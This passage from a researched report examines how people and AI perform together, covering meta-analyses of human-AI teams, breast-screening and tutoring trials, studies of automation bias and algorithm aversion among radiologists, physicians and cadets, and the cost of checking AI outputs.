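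Vaccaro and colleagues think teams did better at creative work because it is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance.

Whether the human or the AI was better at the task made an even larger difference. Teams did 0.46 better than the human alone when the human was the better member, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was.

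These experiments are now old, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, so they offer limited guidance on people working with current language models. The average may also have already been changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis by the same researchers, found that the problem persists with newer AI. It covers only experiments with generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the results, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. On average, teams outperformed unaided people by an effect size of 0.53 but underperformed their better member by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

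Only 171 of those effect sizes could be used for the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The new analysis also excludes work that has not been peer-reviewed, including many tests of the latest models, and the researchers checked only small samples of what their agents did. It does strengthen the case for dividing the work, because teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task came closer to complementarity. That finding is exploratory, since those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways. In both meta-analyses, results varied so much between experiments that nobody can predict from the average how a particular hospital or school will fare.

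### Why confidence scores do not solve the problem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no sensible rule for combining two opinions, such as following whoever is more confident, is guaranteed to avoid these losses.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and makes the generous assumption that each member is calibrated, meaning that when a member puts the chance of "yes" at 90%, the answer is "yes" 90% of the time. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a single answer. It is reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate member. They proved that every reliable strategy essentially always follows the same member, so it hardly involves collaboration.

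An invented example shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI read 150 scans, and each is either 90% or 60% sure of every answer:

- On 90 scans they agree, both are 90% sure, and both are right.
- On 40 scans they agree, both are 60% sure, and both are right on 20.
- On 20 scans they disagree. Each is the more confident one on ten of these, and the less confident one is always right.

Both members are calibrated. Each is right on 90 of the 100 scans it answers with 90% confidence and 30 of the 50 it answers with 60% confidence, for a total of 120 out of 150, or 80%. A team that follows the more confident member is wrong on all 20 scans where the two disagree and gets only 110 right overall, or 73%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers.

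The rule fails because calibration describes each member separately. When the doctor is 90% sure, she is right on 90% of scans overall, but not on 90% of those where the AI disagrees with her. Being 95% sure is not enough to overrule the other member, but being certain is, because a calibrated member who is certain is never wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a team in which one member makes the decisions and the other overrules only obvious errors.

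They identify two other ways to make collaboration work. One is for the members' errors to be independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. The other is to learn from records of how the two behave together. In the example, a hospital with such records would discover that the less confident member is right whenever the two disagree. By following that member, it would get 130 scans right, or 87%.

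The theorem proves that each strategy fails in some setting, but not that it fails often. The strategies use only the probabilities, whereas real people can also look at the scan again or ask the AI for its reasons. Well-calibrated confidence scores are therefore not enough for a hospital choosing software. It also needs to know whether its staff or the software tends to be right when they disagree.

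### Breast screening and maths tutoring

The best evidence of a team gaining from AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the completed MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. About 90% of the mammograms went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

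| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers detected per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Invasive interval cancers** | 75 | 89 |
| **Larger interval cancers (stage T2 or above)** | 38 | 48 |
| **Interval cancers of more aggressive types** | 43 | 59 |
| **Sensitivity (share of cancers detected)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
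| **Specificity (share of healthy women cleared)** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

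Per 1,000 women, the AI-supported group had 1.4 more detected cancers but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. This suggests that most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years. Early detection may have spared some of these women worse disease, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

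MASAI also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it compares two ways of organising radiologists and cannot demonstrate complementarity. ScreenTrustCAD did test the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The team did slightly better than the AI alone, but the confidence intervals overlap.

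Sánchez suggests that screening went well where many experiments did not because the task is bounded and a radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it. The MASAI team also divided the work, and used the software to decide where a second reader was most useful. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial did not vary these features separately.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial in education, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The pupils answered maths questions on Eedi's online platform. When they made a mistake, one group received a prewritten hint, and the other entered a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The platform assigned the tutor or LearnLM at random for each session, and pupils were not told which they had. In LearnLM's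 sessions, a human tutor had to approve, edit or replace each draft message before it was sent.

The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with at most a trivial change, such as deleting an emoji, and a later review of their edits found only five factual errors. Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with supervised AI, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors has a 95% interval of −1.4 to +12.4, so the trial gives stronger evidence that supervised AI is at least about as good as a human tutor than that it is better. The trial also could not measure effects that build up over months, because the same pupil could have both kinds of session.

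This was again a test of augmentation, since no pupil used LearnLM unsupervised. Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger trial in 2026, with 1,525 pupils in four groups. One group has prewritten material, two have supervised AI and one has human tutors. The trial will provide better evidence on learning, because each pupil stays in one group and takes a standardised test, but it cannot show what the supervisor adds to the AI, because it too has no group with unsupervised AI.

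### When the AI is better than the professional

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, fifty American physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

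GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the trial had only six cases, so its scores are weak evidence of how a physician would perform with a current model. The trial's design is still useful because it measured physicians alone, the model alone and the two together. Sánchez found no later randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but that search was not exhaustive.

Research outside medicine has since produced more encouraging results. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, and by 16 points with a weaker model, which scored 39%. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer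 alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which people saw the AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. These teams did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that conversation can raise *s*, perhaps because people who question an AI discover some of its mistakes. Evidently it does not always raise *s*, since the physicians in the 2024 trial could also converse with GPT-4. Multiple-choice questions may be easier to settle by discussion than a complicated diagnosis.

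Even a skilled questioner has less to contribute as the AI improves. In the table, only the AI's accuracy changes, while *r* stays at 0.95 and *s* at 0.3.

| AI alone | Team | *s* needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | above 0.075 |
| 80% | 82% | above 0.20 |
| 90% | 88.5% | above 0.45 |
| 95% | 91.75% | above 0.95 |
| 99% | 94.35% | impossible |

This person improves the results of any AI that is less than about 86% accurate and worsens those of any more accurate AI. To improve on a 99% accurate AI, she would have to change fewer than about one in 330 of its right answers to wrong ones. If she accepted every answer, the team would be exactly as accurate as the AI alone. It might be better to let her overrule the AI only when she is practically certain, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests, or to give her the kinds of case on which she still has a better record than the AI.

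Tutoring may be approaching this point. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 students an hour with an unsupervised AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or no tutoring. They then tested the students on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Gains were 0.58 percentage points lower with AI than with human tutors, a difference small enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence overall, but not for the verbal section alone. However, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI maths teaching was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

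If an AI tutor rarely makes factual errors, a supervisor has to add value by doing something other than correcting them. In the LearnLM trial, 44.3% of the tutors' edits adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because a pupil was getting frustrated, and another 19.5% changed its tone. These edits may keep a pupil working, a benefit that a factual accuracy score would not measure.

An AI's accuracy can also fall after a trial has measured it, particularly where an opponent is trying to deceive it. Suppose an AI identifies 90% of images correctly in an exercise but only 60% once an enemy starts disguising its vehicles. According to the table, an analyst who lowered accuracy in the exercise would now raise it from 60% to 69%. The same could happen with an editor when forgers learn to defeat a newsroom's detection software. In both cases the gain depends on the person's *s* staying the same,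 and *s* will fall if the disguise or forgery deceives people as well.

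## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A person working with an AI can accept its mistakes, which lowers *s* in the formula for team accuracy, or reject its good outputs, which lowers *r*. Researchers call the first tendency automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. The same radiologist can make both errors in one session, so the terms do not describe two opposite kinds of person.

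### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias is the habit of giving automated outputs too much weight. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) quotes an older description of it as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", which means that people use the output as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves.

A commission error is acting on a wrong AI output, such as when a doctor prescribes a drug for a heart condition that the software wrongly detected. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it, such as when an analyst overlooks a vehicle that the software left unmarked. Omission errors may go unnoticed for years because, unlike commission errors, they often leave no diagnosis or written sentence that somebody can later check.

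Omission errors are also harder to study. *What is Human in Judgment?*, which compared West Point cadets with the public, could not test for them because participants always received advice before they had a chance to revise an answer. The experiment with British breast-screening readers did test for them, and found that AI prompts made readers more likely to miss the cancers that the AI had missed. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press.

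### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable reliance

Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should, usually because it has worked well so far. It affects how people monitor the system, whereas automation bias affects how they weigh the evidence they see. A reader who never examines the unmarked part of a scan is complacent, while one who sees a suspicious shadow there and dismisses it because the AI did not mark it shows automation bias. Both miss the cancer, and an accident report could not show which error was responsible. The eye-tracking results fit complacency at least as well as automation bias, although AuntMinnie presents them as confirming automation bias.

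Anchoring is the tendency to be influenced by the first opinion or number a person sees, whoever supplies it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. One of the researchers calls this a form of automation bias, but a colleague's opinion might have had the same effect. Experimenters can only find out whether automation matters by giving some participants identical advice and telling them it came from a person.

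Reasonable reliance on an AI is the hardest thing to distinguish from bias. Suppose a doctor answers 70% of yes-or-no cases correctly, an AI answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they disagree in 34, with the AI right in 27 and the doctor right in seven. If she can't learn more about a case, she should follow the AI whenever they disagree. She will give up seven right answers for wrong ones, and anyone who examined only those seven cases would call her biased. She is biased if another look at the case would have shown her the AI's mistake, or if the AI's record doesn't justify that much deference.

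Experimenters therefore need to measure both how often people accept the AI's mistakes and how often they make the same mistakes without it. Participants need some evidence against which to check the AI's advice. Ideally, experimenters would also vary the AI's accuracy and let participants discover how accurate it is, because someone who relies on the AI reasonably will follow it less at 60% accuracy than at 90%.

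*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measures how often doctors make the same mistakes as an AI even when they cannot see its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw the suggestions in only some of them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not.

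So about seven in ten of the matching errors would probably have happened without the AI's influence. The remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09). The AI also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. Even if the AI misled some doctors, they did better overall by paying attention to it, at least on these deliberately difficult cases. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

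### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in medical AI. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it is not a diagnosis. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

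| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study, says the very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average. In it, Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to affect beginners but was surprised that they affected experts too. The inexperienced group was significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was higher than the true category, an error that could send healthy women for needless tests.

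The drop of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists reflects both the help that right suggestions gave and the harm that wrong ones did, so it does not measure bias alone. Dratsch and colleagues reported no results for the same radiologists reading without suggestions, which would be needed to separate the two effects. Some trust was also reasonable. If a system has been right ten times out of ten, and a person knows nothing else about it, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that it will be right again at 11 in 12, or 92%. The supposed AI was right in only 70% of the next 40 cases.

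The mammograms contained evidence against the AI's wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists found the right category from the same images more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists may therefore have followed the AI partly because they could not read that evidence well. They might need to learn more about mammograms rather than about AI.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel, and on some scans the AI marked one that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each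 group contributed only 30 ratings in each condition, but the false marks clearly caused errors that the inexperienced readers would not otherwise have made.

The two studies' findings about experts differ, possibly because neighbouring BI-RADS categories differ by degree, so even an expert could be persuaded to choose another, whereas an aneurysm is either present or absent. That explanation is untested, and because the mammography experiment included only five very experienced radiologists, the difference may reflect who took part.

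### Physicians trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

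Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for physicians. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They scored the range of diagnoses considered, the use of evidence and the next steps proposed. Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given sound recommendations were also more likely to name the correct diagnosis first, by 18.3 percentage points.

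These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice affected only the other three, the gap on those cases was about 28 points in the overall score and 37 points in the leading diagnosis.

In the trial's registration, Akhtar (2025) treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. That goes too far, since a doctor with flawed advice may score lower not only because it misled her but also because she lacked the sound advice that helped her colleague. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated these effects. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune, but not that the training was useless. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians tested whether a behavioural nudge would help.

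*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without advice.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question in national security, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each.

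Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to depend on people's background in it, which they measured with a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their interpretation, complete beginners are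 averse to AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve alone does not establish this, because it combines changes after right advice with changes after wrong advice. People with the most background in AI changed their answers even less often than beginners did, so by the same measure they could be called the most averse group. Better support comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. When they switched between a right and a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice, the switch corrected their answer only about half the time among those with little background in AI, but nearly 70% of the time among those with a lot.

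When people heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, they changed their answers most often for a human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they changed them more often for an AI. Much of what looks like automation bias in this task may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the task in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. It also separated right advice from wrong. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the easier rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for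 the public, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, while the public responded about equally to tested and untested advisers. The cadets' response was reasonable, since testing is evidence of accuracy. Military education may explain the difference, but people who choose West Point could have differed from the public beforehand, and the public took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

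### Rejecting right advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. It can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe accidents of the opposite kind in 2003, when failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The established practice had been to follow the automated settings.

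Even people who readily follow wrong advice often reject right advice. In the mammography experiment, each group of radiologists rejected the AI's suggested category in about a fifth of the cases where it was right. They may simply have trusted their own reading, without any aversion to AI.

The West Point comparison reports much higher rates of "algorithm aversion", 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and concludes that people were far more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. These rates are hard to believe. The cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 rounds. If the advice was right in about half of the 516, cadets rejected nearly nine in ten right recommendations, even though they had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly. The rates are probably this high because the count includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing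 to change. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot distinguish distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Several things seem to move people between following too much and following too little:

- *A long run of good results* encourages deference. A review cited in the West Point paper found that people made more errors of automation bias with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.
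- *A visible failure* has the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which distrust grew after a system failed, even if it was normally very reliable.
- *Confidence in one's own ability* matters too. In the aircraft task, people who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers more than 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.
- *Difficulty of checking* increases deference, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

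The same person can follow an AI's wrong advice and later reject its right advice. Suppose an AI has been right 98 times in 100, and an editor has stopped checking it. It then makes three embarrassing mistakes in a row, and she stops using it. Its record has fallen only from 98% to about 95%. That record never justified leaving its work unchecked, and it doesn't justify abandoning the AI now, unless the three mistakes suggest that the AI or its material has changed. A senior radiologist quoted in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* suspected that bad experiences with older detection software had left many of his colleagues negative about AI. People may therefore distrust a new system because an earlier one performed badly.

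### Evidence that experts are less easily misled

Some research suggests the problem is smaller. Among the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, those that found no automation bias all tested experts on familiar work. Three of the studies that did find it also tested experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker. The others mostly used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or experts doing something unlike their job, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The survey attributes the difference to people putting in the minimum effort when they have no stake in the result.

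This is plausible, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the experiments above, in which radiologists read mammograms and physicians diagnosed patients. The groups of studies also differ in their tasks, not only in motivation. In most of the studies that found bias, participants had to predict the future, and according to the survey, people rely on AI more when a task is difficult.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in real clinics. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, with help from staff or not at all. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report.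 Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

Tao and colleagues found what they call "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt a chatbot's content, although hurried doctors given a ready-made diagnosis seem likely to copy it. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, did little better than guessing at telling apart the notes doctors wrote after reading a chatbot report and those they wrote without one. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment.

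The comparison is good evidence that the reports did not change doctors' notes in any large and consistent way, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong. The doctors' diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of the cases examined, and open disagreement was rare, between 2.8% and 5.7% across history, diagnosis and tests. In the remaining cases the doctor's note was blank. If the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have concluded anyway, the comparison would not show copying. A few copied mistakes among hundreds of ordinary notes would be just as hard to detect.

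The doctors' comments also suggest that the chatbot had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found it useful for making decisions, and 63 of the 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. That influence may have been harmless, since a suggestion can reassure a doctor without changing what she writes. For a similar reason, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. Unlike most participants in experiments, the specialists also had a patient in the room who could contradict the report.

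### Teachers and journalists

An equivalent experiment in a school would give teachers essays with suggested marks, some of them wrong, and compare their marks with those they give unaided. Much research on AI marking instead measures how closely the AI's marks match a person's, but it can still indicate what wrong advice would look like. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave a set of physics essays 66.3 on average, and AI gave them 52.4. Giving the AI a marking scheme raised its average only to 53.6, but also giving it essays that people had already marked raised it to 64.0.

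A teacher is unlikely to accept or reject a wrong mark suggested by AI outright, but may move part of the way towards it. If she would have given 66, sees a suggestion of 52 and settles on 62, she has moved 4 of the 14 marks, or 29% of the distance. Researchers could use this percentage to compare teachers who see AI marks with teachers who see the same marks attributed to a colleague. A study that counted only accepted and rejected suggestions would miss this four-mark error, but errors of that size across a whole class could change who passes.

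It is also harder to say when a teacher is wrong to follow the AI. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites evidence that teachers' marks can show racial and gender bias, and can become inconsistent when a teacher grades many papers without a break. A teacher who moves her mark towards the AI's may therefore be correcting her own error. Experimenters could use the average mark from several independent markers as the standard, though markers can share a prejudice.

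A fair test for journalists would plant errors in drafts or in automated verdicts on factual claims. One group of editors and fact-checkers would work on these with the source material at hand, and a second group would work from the sources alone. Omission errors matter particularly here, because a fact-checker who relies on software to pick out doubtful claims may never examine the rest. Results for radiologists can suggest what to look for in a newsroom, but they cannot supply the error rate, because a fact-checker can often settle a claim by looking it up, whereas a radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS category can only look at the same image again.

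### How large the problem is in practice

Researchers include many wrong outputs in their experiments so that they have enough to study. The supposed AI in the mammography experiment was wrong in 30% of the test cases, the flawed version of ChatGPT's advice in half, and the aircraft adviser in roughly half. A hospital would not knowingly buy a system that is wrong this often. Because of these high error rates, people accept many more mistakes in the experiments than they would with a good system.

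However, people may be *more* likely to accept a given mistake in practice than in experiments, where participants know that somebody is watching and may suspect a trick. If people defer more to consistently accurate systems, as the review cited in the West Point paper found, they will be least prepared for a mistake when the AI rarely makes one.

The results for inexperienced radiologists illustrate how both can be true. Imagine that they rate 1,000 mammograms.

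| | AI wrong in 30% of cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 5%, and radiologists less alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong suggestions** | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| **Share of these that end in a wrong rating** | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| **Wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion** | 241 | 40 | 48 |
| **Wrong ratings after a right suggestion** | 142 | 193 | 193 |

The 95% figure is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that radiologists treat right suggestions the same way throughout. With the better AI, the number of wrong ratings that follow a wrong suggestion falls by about four-fifths, even though radiologists are more likely to accept each wrong suggestion. In most of the remaining errors, the AI was right and the radiologist chose a different rating. A hospital that investigated only the cases where radiologists accepted a wrong suggestion would miss these errors.

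Sánchez also judges that the medical evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. A hospital could estimate the harm better by occasionally hiding the AI's output on ordinary cases, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in their simulation, and checking how often its staff then make the mistakes the AI made.

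### Whether the sectors share these failures

Commission errors in healthcare and defence partly pass the four-part test. In both, the trigger is a plausible recommendation about a case that the person can also judge without help. The signature is also similar: people abandon answers they would have got right and repeat the adviser's error. The aneurysm study shows this by comparing the same readers with and without AI, and the aircraft task shows it by recording a first answer.

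Wrong advice may have misled people in different ways in the two experiments. Radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion together with the image, so it could affect where they looked and what they noticed. Participants in the aircraft task had already answered when they saw the advice, so it could only make them doubt their answer. The remedy of having people judge a case before they see the AI's output may prevent anchoring, but it does not prevent them from losing confidence in a sound judgement. The aircraft task used this order, and some participants still changed right answers to wrong ones. Researchers would need to vary the order of advice in both settings to find out how much of the process is the same.

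The evidence on omission errors comes from medical images, so extending the mechanism to analysts studying satellite pictures is a prediction, though a reasonable one. In education and journalism, teachers and editors certainly receive AI advice, in the form of suggested marks and drafts. Signs that they follow it when it is wrong would be marks that drift towards the AI's, and published errors that appear in the draft but not in the sources.

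Algorithm aversion is harder to treat as a single mechanism, because people reject correct outputs for different reasons. A radiologist may do so because she trusts her own reading of the scan more, because older software raised too many false alarms, or because she dislikes AI. A more accurate system might eventually win over a radiologist who remembers the false alarms, but it would not persuade one who never considers the output.

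## The cost of checking and the wearing out of attention

People also leave an AI's outputs unchecked because checking takes time. Someone who knows that a system makes mistakes may still stop looking for them if the search is more trouble than the mistakes are.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making if:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

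Suppose an uncaught error creates 100 minutes of extra work for an office, and a 2-minute check catches 60% of errors. If 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, each check prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes of extra work, more than the 2 minutes it takes. If only 1% are wrong, each check prevents an average of 0.6 minutes of extra work, less than it takes. Checking saves time overall only if more than about 3.3% of outputs are wrong.

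An office that follows this rule will stop checking once the AI is good enough. It may also use the AI for more work, perhaps 1,000 items instead of 100.

| | Older AI, checked | Better AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **Items** | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Error rate** | 5% | 1% |
| **Errors** | 5 | 10 |
| **Errors caught** | 3 | 0 |
| **Uncaught errors** | 2 | 10 |
| **Minutes spent on checks and uncaught errors, per item** | 4 | 1 |

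Uncaught errors rise from 2 to 10 even though the AI is five times as accurate. The office's decision not to check all 1,000 items is still sensible by its own accounts, because checking them would take 2,000 minutes and save only 600.

Those accounts may leave out most of the harm. If each error also wastes 300 minutes of a customer's time, the total loss is 400 minutes. A check then saves 2.4 minutes even at a 1% error rate, so the office should keep checking. In healthcare, journalism, education and defence, much of the loss falls on patients, readers, students and civilians, so a professional who counts only her own time will stop checking too early.

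The rule also leaves out what an office learns about the AI by checking. An office that has stopped checking will not notice if the error rate goes back up to 5%. Checking a random 100 of the 1,000 items would take 200 minutes and find about three errors at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower rate. That can be worth doing even when the errors caught would not by themselves justify the time.

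### Who can check cheaply

How long a check takes depends heavily on what the checker already knows. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations, two of which help fund his research centre, how much time their human checks take. At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, AI writes a short version of each finished story. An editor there estimated that the reporter who wrote the story takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, and that a second check by an editor adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing.

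At the slow end of these estimates, the two checks take about as long as writing the summary without AI, though an editor would presumably read that version too. Trattner contrasts the newsroom with a survey in which American employees said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but was not. He thinks checking is faster in the newsroom because the reporter already knows what a correct summary would contain, while an office worker often has to find out. This is plausible, but the office workers were also dealing with longer documents.

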